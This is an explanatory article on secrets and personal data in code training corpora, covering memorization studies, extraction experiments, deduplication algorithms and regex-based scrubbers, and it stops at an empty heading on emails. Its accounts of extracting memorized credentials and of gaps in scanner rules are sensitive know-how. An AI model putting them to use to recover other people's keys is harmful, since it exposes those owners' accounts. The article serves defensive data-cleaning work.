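# Cleaning private data out of code training sets: deduplication, secret and personal-data scrubbing, and the limits of rule-based filters

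## What private data is in code corpora, and how can a model repeat it?

Code language models complete, write and explain software. Developers train them on a code corpus, a large collection of source code files copied mostly from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. Programmers often leave private data in these files. Some of it is secrets, strings that grant access to a system: passwords, private cryptographic keys, tokens, and API keys, which a program uses to identify itself to another company's service. The rest is personal data (also called "personally identifiable information", or PII), such as names, email addresses, usernames and IP addresses. A model can reproduce some of these strings for anyone who gives it the right opening text.

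Developers try to prevent this mainly by cleaning the corpus before training. Deduplication removes repeated copies of files. Scrubbing uses hand-written rules or a detector trained on labelled examples to find secrets and personal data, then deletes or replaces them. Developers can also use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer reproduces chosen strings. How well these methods work depends first on what the corpora contain.

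### How developers gather a code corpus

Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Stack* how they built a large public code corpus. They took 220.92 million repository names from GHArchive, a public log of activity on GitHub. (A repository is a project's folder, together with the record of its past changes.) They were able to download 137.36 million of these repositories; owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. The downloads held 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct. They left out binary files and most files above 1 MB, then used a licence-detection program to keep only files under permissive licences, which let others copy and change the code with few conditions. That left 3.1 terabytes of code in 30 programming languages.

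None of those steps checks for passwords, so a settings file with a working database login can pass the size limit and the licence check.

Code corpora have since grown. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, published in 2026, draws on 224 million repositories and exceeds 110 terabytes. The full version keeps file contents exactly as they were on GitHub. Hugging Face warns that these may include emails, credentials and API keys, and leaves users to redact them. It also offers a separate, redacted version for training.

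Many developers reuse such datasets instead of crawling everything themselves. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a general language model, combined public datasets with its developers' own crawl of GitHub repositories that had at least 10 stars (user bookmarks). According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), that model's developers mask personal data in the corpora they collect in-house but leave public datasets as they are, reasoning that the publishers already handle it. Any personal data the publishers missed then enters the new model's training data.

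### Where the private data sits

Configuration code is the obvious place to find private data. A program that connects to a database or a router needs an address, a username and a password, and the quickest way to supply them is to type them into the script or a settings file. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that a code model had output a few lines of Python containing a public IP address, a username and a password for a network device, all copied from the training data.

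Comments and documentation can contain credentials, contact details, directory structures, logged information and developers' discussions (Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2023, *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*). Usage examples are another source, because an author showing how a service works may paste in a session with real tokens.

A licence header is the comment block at the top of a file that states who owns the code and how others may use it. It usually includes a name and often an email address, and a project may repeat the same header in hundreds of files.

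Test files often contain keys and passwords because some tests need them to run. Yang and colleagues report a case in which the model reproduced a private key from a class that tests message signing in Bitcoin software. They warn that the key might expose financial accounts. But since the key came from a test class, it is at least as likely that a programmer generated it for the test and that it protects no real account.

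Private data can also remain in commit history, where it is less visible. Git, the system that records changes to most projects, keeps every earlier version of a file. A programmer who notices a password and deletes it therefore leaves it in the history, and the record of the deletion contains the deleted line. Whether the password reaches a model depends on what the corpus builders collect. The Stack v3 copies each repository as of the latest commit on its main branch, so it leaves out passwords that survive only in older versions. StarCoderData, an earlier dataset used in *EngGPT2* (2026), includes 32 GB of commits and 54 GB of GitHub issues (discussion threads about bugs and requests) alongside 783 GB of code. Its publishers also filtered the commits and issues and removed personal data from them.

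### Live secrets, revoked secrets, placeholders and published names

Strings that look alike to a scanner can need different treatment. A live secret is one that its service still accepts. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, a 2026 article from the company that makes the scanner, counted 221,303 live credentials in public datasets, 51,571 of them in The Stack and its copies. Deleting a live key from one corpus leaves the other copies in place, so its owner also has to revoke it with the provider.

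A revoked key no longer grants access, but its text is unchanged, so only testing it against the service can distinguish it from a live one. The code around a revoked key can still matter. Yang and colleagues point out that a user who receives a program with a hardcoded password may replace it with their own, which is an insecure habit. Redacting the key still leaves code that shows a credential being hardcoded.

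Placeholders are dummy values such as "YOUR_API_KEY" or an address at example.com. Removing them protects nobody and takes away examples of what a model should write where a key belongs. A careless replacement can also break the code.

Personal data is harder to sort, because it can't be checked by testing it against a service. A maintainer who puts a name and address in a licence header usually wants credit and bug reports, and many licences require others to keep the notice. Al-Kaswan and Izadi object that even people who publish their details willingly have a certain audience in mind, and may not want a model to repeat those details to the whole world. They call this the re-purposed data problem. Other personal data reaches GitHub by accident, or because someone posted it maliciously. In all of these cases, the person can't cancel a name the way an owner can cancel a key. European and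 Californian law give people a right to ask for deletion, but this is of limited use to someone who does not know that a corpus contains their address.

Some developers already treat different kinds of private data differently. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) drops a whole repository if it contains server-side secrets such as cloud keys, but only redacts client-side keys, which are common in mobile and web projects. It also strips licence headers, which removes the names and credit in them.

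### From training to memorization

Training turns each file into a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole file x₁, …, x_N is the product of these steps:

Pr(x₁, …, x_N) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise this product, or equivalently to lower its negative logarithm, which is the loss. For most code, the adjustment generalizes because a loop in one file resembles loops in thousands of others. A random key shares only its format with other keys, so training can lower the loss on the rest of it only by making that particular string more likely after that particular context. The loss weights a token of a key the same as a bracket.

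A model has memorized a string from its training data if it can reproduce the string when given suitable preceding text. Formally, *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines a string s as memorized if there is a prefix p for which s is the model's most likely continuation, and p followed by s occurs in the training data. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) fixes the prompt length and defines a string as k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when given the k tokens before it. Extraction means prompting a model to produce such a string. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that repetition makes extraction easier.

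The formal definition counts an output as memorized even if the model could have guessed it. Chu and colleagues give the example of a copyright line that names someone called Daniel, which the model follows with daniel@gmail.com. A model that had never trained on that line might well produce the same address, since the prompt contains the first name and Gmail is a very common provider.

### How to grade a filter

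Measuring or removing private data in a corpus requires a filter that flags suspicious strings. Precision, recall and F1 measure how well the filter works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are secrets or personal data. Recall is the share of all secrets and personal data in the corpus that the filter flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose a set of files contains 100 real secrets, and a filter flags 120 strings, 80 of which are real secrets. Its precision is 80/120, or 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73. This filter would damage code needlessly in 40 places and leave 20 secrets in the corpus. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A filter that flagged 100,000 strings to catch all 100 secrets would have an F1 of 0.002, even though the ordinary average of its precision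 and recall would be about 50%.

### How much of one Python corpus is at risk

Chu and colleagues made the largest count of this kind for a single code corpus and its associated models. They scanned a cleaned public collection of about 5.3 million Python files from GitHub with detect-secrets, a rule-based tool that searches for text patterns typical of data such as keys and email addresses. After they discarded local IP addresses and emails containing the word "example", 939,665 files, about 18% of the corpus, still had a flagged string. The share with a real secret or a real person's data may differ, since Chu and colleagues caution that pattern rules limit both the accuracy and the coverage of the scan.

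They then measured how well two small models predict the flagged strings. They used memorization accuracy, the share of next-token predictions a model gets right as it moves through a sequence from left to right, choosing its most likely token at each position. A sequence of N tokens has N − 1 such predictions. Their example is the sentence "This file is part of EasyBuild created by the HPC team." It has 12 tokens, counting the full stop, and the model gets 6 of the 11 predictions right, a score of 54.55%.

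For the large count, they scored only the tokens of the flagged strings, each preceded by up to 128 tokens of ordinary code from the same file, and averaged the scores if a file had several such strings. To save computation, they examined only files within a length limit, such as 512 tokens. They counted a file as sensitive memorization if its score exceeded the model's average score on files outside its training data.

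| | CodeParrot-small | CodeGen-350M-Mono |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged files examined | 473,994 | 501,549 |
| Threshold | 45.57% | 48.79% |
| Files above the threshold | 376,740 | 363,806 |
| Share of examined files | 79% | 73% |
| Share of all 5.3 million files | 7.1% | 6.9% |

These models were found to memorize sensitive data from about 7% of all the files in the training corpus. Among the flagged files that Chu and colleagues examined, roughly three in four met the threshold for memorization.

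That threshold is low. It is an average, so many files from outside the training data score above it too, about half if the scores are spread evenly. The outside files were also in languages such as Ruby, PHP, Rust and Lua, which Chu and colleagues chose because the models had not trained on them, while the flagged strings came from Python, the language both models specialize in. A Python model should do worse on Rust than on new Python, which lowers the threshold. But the scores covered the first 128 tokens of each file, which often contain standard licence text that is easy to predict. This raises the threshold, so the net error is uncertain. A fairer threshold would come from flagged strings in Python files written after the models' release.

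The strings are also partly predictable. Most email addresses end in one of a few domains, IP addresses alternate digits and dots, and keys from a given provider often begin with the same characters. Predictable words raised the score of the EasyBuild sentence. The model got "is", "part", "of", "by", "the" and "team" right and missed both distinctive words, "EasyBuild" and "HPC", yet its score of 54.55% is above both thresholds in the table. Chu and colleagues have a stricter measure, which lets the model continue freely and counts matching runs of tokens. The same sentence scores 10.9% on runs of three tokens, below the corresponding thresholds of 17.66% and 18.24%. They used the looser measure for the large count because it is faster.

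Memorization accuracy can also overstate leakage because the model receives the correct token after each wrong prediction and continues from there. An attacker has no correct tokens to supply, and a key with one wrong character does not work. CodeGen's developers also never released its Python training set, as Kocetkov and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot confirm that a given file was in it.

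The 7% figure is too low for two other reasons. About half of the flagged files were too long for the analysis and could not count toward the 7%. Both models are also tiny, and memorization clearly rises with model size. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested models of several sizes on 1,000 Python passages that a mid-sized CodeGen model had already reproduced from a longer prompt. The 350-million-parameter version reproduced 10% of them exactly, and the 16-billion-parameter version 47%. Neither figure is a general rate of memorization, because the passages were preselected.

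So the 7% is best read as the share of files with a flagged string that the model predicts fairly well. Firmer evidence comes from the 10,000 files with very high scores, around 90% or more, that Chu and colleagues collected for each of five models as targets for their unlearning method. Random samples from the CodeParrot-small set averaged 99.74%, which is hard to reach by guessing domains and prefixes.

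Yang and colleagues had the larger CodeParrot model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, generate 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens from only a start marker, then scanned them with the same tool. The outputs contained 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys that exactly matched strings in the training data. The large share of emails is consistent with the other text the model reproduced, as 216 of 381 sampled memorized snippets contained licence or copyright text. Because the prompts did not target specific data, these counts do not measure the risk that someone who already has the code surrounding a key could prompt for it directly.

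The models in these experiments are old and small by 2026 standards, but the problem persists. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) recovered credentials from three deployed models that return only text, and found each credential on public GitHub. The study did not test whether any of them still worked.

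## How does deduplication work, and what does it leave behind?

Developers adopted deduplication mainly to improve models and reduce training costs. Programmers often copy each other's projects, so most files in a raw crawl are duplicates. Only about one in ten of the files downloaded for The Stack was distinct. Repeated files waste computing time, and test problems that also appear in the training data inflate a model's score. *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023) mentions this contamination as one reason for deduplication. (BigCode is the open collaboration that built The Stack and the code models SantaCoder and StarCoder.) Deduplication also helps privacy, because a model is more likely to memorize a string that occurs many times. But it leaves at least one copy of everything, and thousands of copies of some secrets.

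### Identical files

The simplest method finds files that match exactly. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called its hash. Identical files always get the same hash, and with a good function such as SHA-256, different files practically never do. A program reads each file once, computes its hash and drops the file if the hash is already on the list of those it has seen. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the list for The Stack's 5.28 billion distinct files would take about 170 GB, which fits in the memory of one large server.

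Changing a single character in a file gives a completely different hash, so some developers compare stripped-down versions of files to catch trivial edits. According to *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), CodeGen's developers hashed files with SHA-256, while AlphaCode's ignored whitespace and InCoder's compared only the sequence of alphanumeric tokens. Ignoring whitespace and punctuation catches copies that differ only in those, but still misses copies with a different name, year or key.

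Exact hashing helps most with secrets in forks, which are copies of a project under another user's account. If 500 forks contain the same settings file with the same password, deduplication removes 499 of those files.

### Repeated passages

Two files can share a long passage and differ everywhere else. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. To remove such passages, they searched for runs of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in more than one document and deleted the extra copies.

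Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long, so they used a suffix array. The program joins the whole corpus into one long sequence. A suffix is the text from any position through to the end, and the program sorts all the suffixes alphabetically. For the word "banana", the result is:

| Suffix, in sorted order | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
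| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

Sorting puts suffixes that begin the same way next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours and share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at positions 2 and 4. The program can therefore find every repeated string in one pass by comparing each entry with the next. It stores only the starting positions, since the text is already in the corpus.

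Lee and colleagues built the array for C4's 350 GB of text in under 12 hours on a rented machine with 96 processor cores. The array took up 1.5 TB. Finding and removing the duplicates then took less than an hour. About 7% of C4's tokens were in repeated sequences of at least 50 tokens.

The researchers set the threshold at 50 tokens to be cautious. Runs of fewer than 10 tokens often recur in ordinary writing. When they checked 25-token matches by hand, they found no false positives, and they doubled that length for safety. But a threshold this high can leave repeated secrets in the data. A 40-character key made of ordinary letters and digits takes at most 40 tokens, so the method removes it only where the surrounding text repeats too. A private cryptographic key that fills many lines is long enough to reach the threshold by itself.

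A lower threshold would catch more keys, but it would also delete import lists, standard loops and other short passages that programs legitimately share. Such deletions are riskier in code than in web pages, because a program with a line missing may not run.

### Near-copies of whole files

Near-deduplication removes a whole file if it closely resembles another. It usually measures resemblance by n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The tokens here are usually words split at spaces or punctuation, so a long key may count as a single token. If A and B are the sets of 5-grams in two files, their Jaccard similarity is

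J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two files is the number of distinct 5-grams that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 if the files contain the same 5-grams and 0 if they share none.

A set of 42 million files has about 880 trillion pairs, too many to compare directly. MinHash speeds up each comparison, and locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most comparisons.

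MinHash applies a hash function to every 5-gram in a file and keeps only the smallest result. Of all the 5-grams that occur in either of two files, each is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The files have the same minimum if that 5-gram occurs in both, and different minimums if it doesn't. The chance that their minimums match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity, which is the share of those 5-grams that occur in both files. The program repeats this with a few hundred hash functions, which gives each file a short list of minimums called its signature. The share of positions at which two signatures match estimates how similar the files are.

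LSH cuts each signature into b bands of r values. If two files agree on every value in at least one band, the program puts them in the same bucket and treats them as a possible match. For two files with similarity s, the chance of agreeing on one value is s, and on a whole band s^r. The chance of failing in a given band is 1 − s^r, and of failing in all b bands (1 − s^r)^b. So the chance of a match is

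1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 25 bands of 10 values, the formula gives:

| Similarity of the two files | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 94% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

A "threshold of 0.7" is therefore the midpoint of a steep curve, where half of the pairs are missed. A few much less similar pairs match by chance. Using more bands or longer signatures can make the curve steeper, but takes more computation. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 values, which gives a 99.5% chance of a match at 0.8 and 30% at 0.7. (Their formula swaps b and r.) They then computed the true similarity of each candidate pair and discarded the false matches.

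Matching pairs form clusters. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C have much less in common. A program that keeps one file per cluster can therefore delete a file that doesn't closely resemble the one it keeps. The largest cluster in C4 had 250,933 pages.

Near-deduplication is harder to spread over many machines than a filter that checks one file at a time, because its buckets have to cover the whole corpus. Ben Allal and colleagues needed about 10 hours to deduplicate 42 million Java files with ordinary multiprocessing, and less than 40 minutes with a distributed version. On larger corpora, the space taken up by the index of buckets also becomes a problem. *LSHBloom* (2024) saves space by replacing the index with Bloom filters, compact tables that record which values have already occurred. A Bloom filter never misses a value it has recorded,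 but it occasionally reports a new value as already recorded, so a few files that had no duplicate are removed too.

### What settings suit code?

The first version of The Stack used single words instead of 5-grams, with a threshold of 0.85. Ben Allal and colleagues tested alternatives on a sample of 200,000 Python files, comparing the clusters with the files' true similarity. Single words produced about 20% false positives at 0.85, probably because unrelated Python programs can use many of the same words in a different order. Longer n-grams reduced the false positives but missed more real duplicates. The team settled on 5-grams and a threshold of 0.7, which removed a further 16–20% of files.

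Even these settings missed 24% of the duplicates among files more than 0.85 similar, down from 35% with the old ones. The formula predicts a miss rate under 1% for 25 bands of 10 values, so developers who want to know how many copies remain need to measure the miss rate on real files.

The stricter settings also produced a better model. Ben Allal and colleagues trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Java, JavaScript and Python, with and without the extra deduplication. The extra step removed about a fifth of the data but raised scores by 1–3% on HumanEval and 1–4% on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems with automatic tests. When filling in a missing line, the model improved in Python and Java but fell from 61% to 57% in JavaScript. The gains are small, but they mean a developer can deduplicate for privacy without losing much quality.

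In 2023, StarCoder's developers used the same settings of 5-grams and 0.7 for all their programming languages and for notebooks, which mix code with text and results. They didn't deduplicate the commits because they ran out of time, or the GitHub issues because they thought duplicates were unlikely there.

Leaving commits out of deduplication is worrying because successive commits to one file can repeat the same unchanged lines. StarCoder's developers kept the whole file for about a fifth of commits, and for the rest kept only the changed lines and up to 32 lines around them. If a password is next to a setting that a programmer changes every week, the training data may include the password dozens of times.

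### Two leaked keys, worked through

Suppose two settings files of 100 tokens each are identical except for an API key, a single token somewhere in the middle. Each file has 96 5-grams, five of which contain the key, so the files share the other 91. If no 5-gram repeats within a file, the two files together have 91 + 5 + 5 = 101 distinct 5-grams, and their similarity is 91/101, or about 0.90. With 25 bands of 10 values, the files match more than 99.9% of the time.

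The program deletes one file and keeps the other, including its key. If a thousand users had each pasted their own key into the same template, near-deduplication would have the useful side effect of removing nearly all of those keys. But if one of the two files were the original template, with a placeholder where the key belongs, the program might happen to delete that harmless file and keep the one with the live key.

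Punctuation inside the key makes a match less likely because it splits the key into more tokens. If the key splits into 10 tokens, the files share 82 of 110 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.75, and deduplication misses about one such pair in four.

Suppose a programmer pastes one key into 1,000 different programs. Each program has 1,000 tokens, and any two share only the 10-token line containing the key. Two such files share six of their 1,986 5-grams, so their similarity is 0.003 and the chance of a match is practically zero. Their hashes also differ, and the shared line is usually too short for the 50-token rule, so all 1,000 copies of the key stay in the corpus. The same happens on the web, where one key can appear on thousands of pages.

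Near-deduplication is therefore good at removing different keys from similar files, but it doesn't help when the same key appears in dissimilar files. That case carries a greater risk of memorization because a single string occurs many times.

### How much does repetition matter?

Three studies from 2021 and 2022 established the link between repetition and memorization. All three used models that are small by today's standards and were trained mostly on web text.

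Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on a near-deduplicated version, and one on a version without repeated passages of 50 tokens. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt, and counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, deduplication had cut the share of memorized tokens at least tenfold, from 1.93% with the original to 0.19% with near-deduplication and 0.14% with repeated passages removed.

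However, this measure wouldn't count a short secret, such as a 30-token key, that a model produced in the middle of new text. Lee and colleagues caution that deduplication isn't enough to remove sensitive data such as bank passwords.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that the risk grows much faster than the number of copies. They counted how often each 100-character string occurred in the training data, had models generate large amounts of text, and counted how often each string came out. A string with 10 copies in the training data came out about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. If that relationship holds throughout, doubling the number of copies makes a string about eight times as likely to appear in the output.

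Lee and colleagues trained one model on the original C4 dataset and another on a version without repeated passages. When another group compared the two, the second model produced about 20 times less text copied from the training data.

Multiple passes through the data undo some of this benefit, because each pass trains the model on every string again. In the smallest model Kandpal and colleagues tested, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the amount of copying, whether or not a string had duplicates.

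An attacker who generates text at random must also work out which parts of it come from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested three scoring methods for doing this, and all three performed close to chance on strings that occurred only once in the training data. But with the threshold set so that only 0.1% of new text was wrongly flagged, the best method still identified about 10% of those strings. An attacker looking for API keys may not need such a method, because they can test a key by trying it on the service it belongs to.

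Random generation also understates what a model has memorized, since a suitable prompt can draw out much more. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, using prompts from their training data, The Pile, a text collection that includes open source code. Most strings in The Pile are rare, so a random sample would have contained few heavily repeated ones. The researchers therefore grouped strings by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and took 1,000 strings of each length from each group. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each string and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly.

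The share of strings they could extract rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, and also rose with model size and prompt length. For the largest model, 50-token prompts extracted 33% of the strings and 450-token prompts extracted 65%. These percentages don't apply to The Pile as a whole, because the sample deliberately overrepresented repeated strings. To rule out lucky guesses, they tried the same prompts on GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the strings, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

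Carlini and colleagues then tested the three C4 models. Among strings with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the model trained on data with repeated passages removed had memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained without deduplication. The benefit disappeared for strings with more than about 100 copies. They suspect that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes must miss some copies, so a string with thousands of slightly different copies would still have many left.

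This threefold reduction is much smaller than the 10-fold and 20-fold reductions above, largely because the prompts were different. Deduplication does more to stop a model from producing private data by accident than to stop someone from extracting it when they already have the text that comes before it. In code, that text is often easy to get, because the opening lines of popular settings files are public.

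### Near-copies that escape

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) confirmed that slightly different copies add to memorization. The researchers inserted made-up sequences of 100 tokens into books, 10 times each, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. In some runs the copies were identical, and in others the researchers replaced a few tokens in each copy. They then tested how well they could use the model's probabilities to distinguish the inserted sequences from similar ones outside the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

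A single copy scored 0.59, ten identical copies scored 0.90, and ten copies with four tokens replaced in each scored 0.87. Yet four replacements, spread evenly over the sequence, were enough to avoid detection by a filter that requires 50 matching tokens in a row.

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) repeats the same team's experiment on four other models and expresses the effect of a near-copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. A near-copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy in the models with reported figures. With half its tokens replaced, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Adding tokens weakened the effect little, and a copy with 10 random tokens inserted after every 20 original ones counted for 0.70. Changing the order mattered more, and the figure fell to 0.53 when a tenth of all token pairs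 had swapped order.

This depended mostly on shared wording and very little on shared meaning. Paraphrases by other language models counted for only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, with higher values for those that kept more of the original words. Imperial College London's news article on the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, is misleading here because it includes "reworded" text among the copies that contribute nearly as much as exact ones.

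Shilov and colleagues then looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already cut nearly half of the original data by removing near-duplicate documents, but more than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies and searched for variants. On average, each had about 4,000 more copies that differed by 14 edits or fewer. Filtering out 50-token matches removed many of these, but about 2,500 near-copies per sequence remained within 20 edits, and 6,000 within 30. The researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated text, and an average sequence will have far fewer near-copies.

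None of these experiments used secrets, for which it matters where the copies differ. The two settings files above are identical except for the key, so training on both reinforces the template but not either key. Repetition is dangerous when the key or address stays the same and the text around it changes. This happens in licence headers, where a project may change only the year or the file's description between files. The files are too different for near-deduplication, and the small changes can break the header into matching runs of fewer than 50 tokens. The model then trains on the same address hundreds of times, in almost the same context each time.

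### Strings that occur only once

Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of each secret, which a model might still memorize. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two models trained on deduplicated data, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. Amber-7B's training data includes StarCoderData. The study concentrated on text that is hard to compress, such as a random key, because simple patterns are easy to memorize but rarely sensitive. The researchers gave the models 32 tokens from a training sequence and counted how many edits it would take to turn the output into the true next 64 tokens.

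The models had memorized only a small fraction of these sequences, but they retained those through tens of thousands of further training steps. Some sequences seemed absent at one point in training, but the model later reproduced them nearly intact without having trained on them again. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization. They could also recover such sequences earlier by making small random changes to the model's parameters, trying 200 changes per sequence and keeping the best result. The same procedure failed on sequences the model had not yet trained on, so the recovered sequences weren't chance matches.

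This is a problem for anyone who tests a model for leaks before release, because a secret that doesn't come out in the test may still be in the parameters. Duan and colleagues suggest checking the loss on the sequence instead, since the model assigns latent sequences a clearly higher probability than ones it has not memorized. Such an attack requires access to the parameters, which anyone has for an openly released model, and a way to recognize the right answer among 200 candidates. For most text an attacker has no way to do this, but for a live key they can try each candidate on the service.

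It is less certain that the memorized sequences occurred only once. Duan and colleagues print two examples, a stock reply from a chat-room bot and a disclaimer from a personal website, and both probably have many near-copies elsewhere. They repeated the analysis without sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training example. But a near-copy with one word changed every 20 tokens would pass that check, and by Shilov and colleagues' measurements it would add more than half as much to memorization as an exact copy. The study therefore shows that models memorize some text that survives deduplication. It is weaker evidence that they memorize a random key that occurs once, with nothing similar elsewhere.

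### Should developers deduplicate before or after scrubbing?

Deduplication leaves secrets behind, so developers also need to scrub the corpus, and each step affects the other. Deduplicating first takes the least computation. If only one file in ten is distinct, removing identical files first cuts the scrubber's work by about 90%. This doesn't make scrubbing less effective, because the scrubber would have treated every identical copy the same way.

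In the example of the two settings files, scrubbing before near-deduplication would replace both keys with the same marker, such as "<KEY>". The files would then be identical, so even exact hashing would remove one of them. The choice of which file to keep would matter only if the scrubber had missed a key. In that case, the program could use the scrubber's results to keep the file with fewer suspicious strings.

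This works only if the scrubber always inserts the same marker. Ben Allal and colleagues replaced each email address with five random characters followed by "@example.com". If two identical 100-token files contain three well-separated email addresses, and the scrubber draws new random characters each time, the scrubbed files differ in three tokens. They share 81 of 111 distinct 5-grams, so their similarity drops from 1 to 0.73. With 25 bands of 10 values, near-deduplication misses about a third of such pairs, and exact hashing misses all of them.

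Removing repeated passages before scrubbing also risks cutting a secret in two. Keys from one provider often begin with the same characters, so two files can share a long passage that ends in the first few characters of two different keys. The program then deletes the passage from one file, including the start of its key, and leaves the rest of the key behind. A scrubber that recognizes keys by their opening characters, or by a word such as "password" in front of them, will no longer find it. A partial key is less useful to an attacker, but a person's name or a password after such a passage could remain whole and lose only the words that would have helped the scrubber find it.

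Ben Allal and colleagues near-deduplicated their data, scrubbed it, and then near-deduplicated it again with the stricter settings. They chose this order because they were short of time, and did not compare it with others. The choice therefore has to rest on how the methods work, which favours removing identical files first, then scrubbing with fixed markers, and only then removing near-copies and repeated passages. The drawback is that the scrubber has to process the near-copies too. SantaCoder's stricter settings removed 16–20% of the files left by an earlier round of near-deduplication, so near-copies would make up an even larger share of the files to be scrubbed. The extra work adds more computing time with a trained detector than with hand-written rules.

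Deduplication doesn't help with a key that appears in 1,000 different programs, whether it runs before or after scrubbing. It leaves every copy in place, so the scrubber has to find them all. If the scrubber misses even a few dozen, the model may still memorize the key.

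## How do rule-based scrubbers find secrets and personal data?

A rule-based filter flags a string because of its format, its apparent randomness or the words around it. Programmers write most of these rules as regular expressions, which are short patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, `[0-9]{4}` matches any four digits. The square brackets list the allowed characters, and the braces set how many must appear.

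Corpus builders often borrow their rules from tools designed for another purpose. *detect-secrets*, the scanner used in several of the studies above, warns programmers when they are about to publish a secret. A person reviews the warnings and can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. Millions of files produce too many warnings to review, so a scrubber deletes or replaces every string it flags, and each false alarm damages a file.

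### Fixed formats

Suppose a company called Acme issues keys that consist of "acme_" followed by 24 letters or digits. The regular expression `acme_[A-Za-z0-9]{24}` finds such a key in any kind of file, whatever the name of the variable that holds it.

Some real providers use formats like this. Amazon's access key IDs consist of AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits, and Google's API keys begin with AIza. These strings almost never occur by accident. In random Base64 text, a common way to write binary data using 64 characters, the Amazon pattern would match at about six positions in every trillion.

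Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) used such patterns in *How Bad Can It Git?* to search GitHub for 15 kinds of API key and four kinds of private key. In the files they collected over six months, 99.3% of the distinct matches passed three tests for whether they looked like genuine keys. The researchers never tried the keys on the services they were for, so the 99.3% figure doesn't show how many worked.

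Most services' keys don't have a recognizable format. Meli and colleagues examined about 50 well-known services whose keys would be dangerous to leak, and found distinctive formats on only 11 platforms. Amazon's access key ID has a recognizable format, but a sensitive request also needs a second key, which has no fixed prefix. Finding the ID helps locate the second key. When the researchers searched the five lines before and after such partial credentials, they found a matching piece in at least 80% of the files from their six-month search.

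Private cryptographic keys are easy to spot because they usually start with a line such as "BEGIN RSA PRIVATE KEY". But the key itself is on the lines below, so a scrubber that removes only the matching line leaves the secret in place. The *detect-secrets* documentation lists multi-line secrets among those the tool won't catch.

Token formats also change. In 2021, GitHub introduced prefixes such as "ghp_" for its tokens and expected them to cut false positives to 0.5%. It also made the last six characters a checksum of the rest, so a scanner can recognize a fake token without contacting GitHub. GitHub (2026) announced that tokens with the prefix "ghs_" would grow from 40 characters to about 520, and warned that the expression `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` might no longer match. That expression requires 36 letters or digits right after the prefix, but the new format has an ID number and then an underscore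 there. A code corpus contains files from many years, so its scrubber needs a rule for every format a provider has used.

Many rules also require a space, quotation mark or other punctuation on each side of the key. This prevents matches in the middle of long encoded data, but it can also exclude real keys. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* (2025) reports hundreds of live keys on GitHub that various scanners missed because of this requirement or rules about nearby words. Some were in Jupyter notebooks, which store a line break as a backslash and the letter n. A key at the start of a line can therefore have an "n" directly before it, and the rule rejects it. Semgrep sells a competing scanner, but anyone can check this example against the rules. Semgrep dropped the punctuation requirement for keys that are distinctive enough without it.

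### Emails and IP addresses

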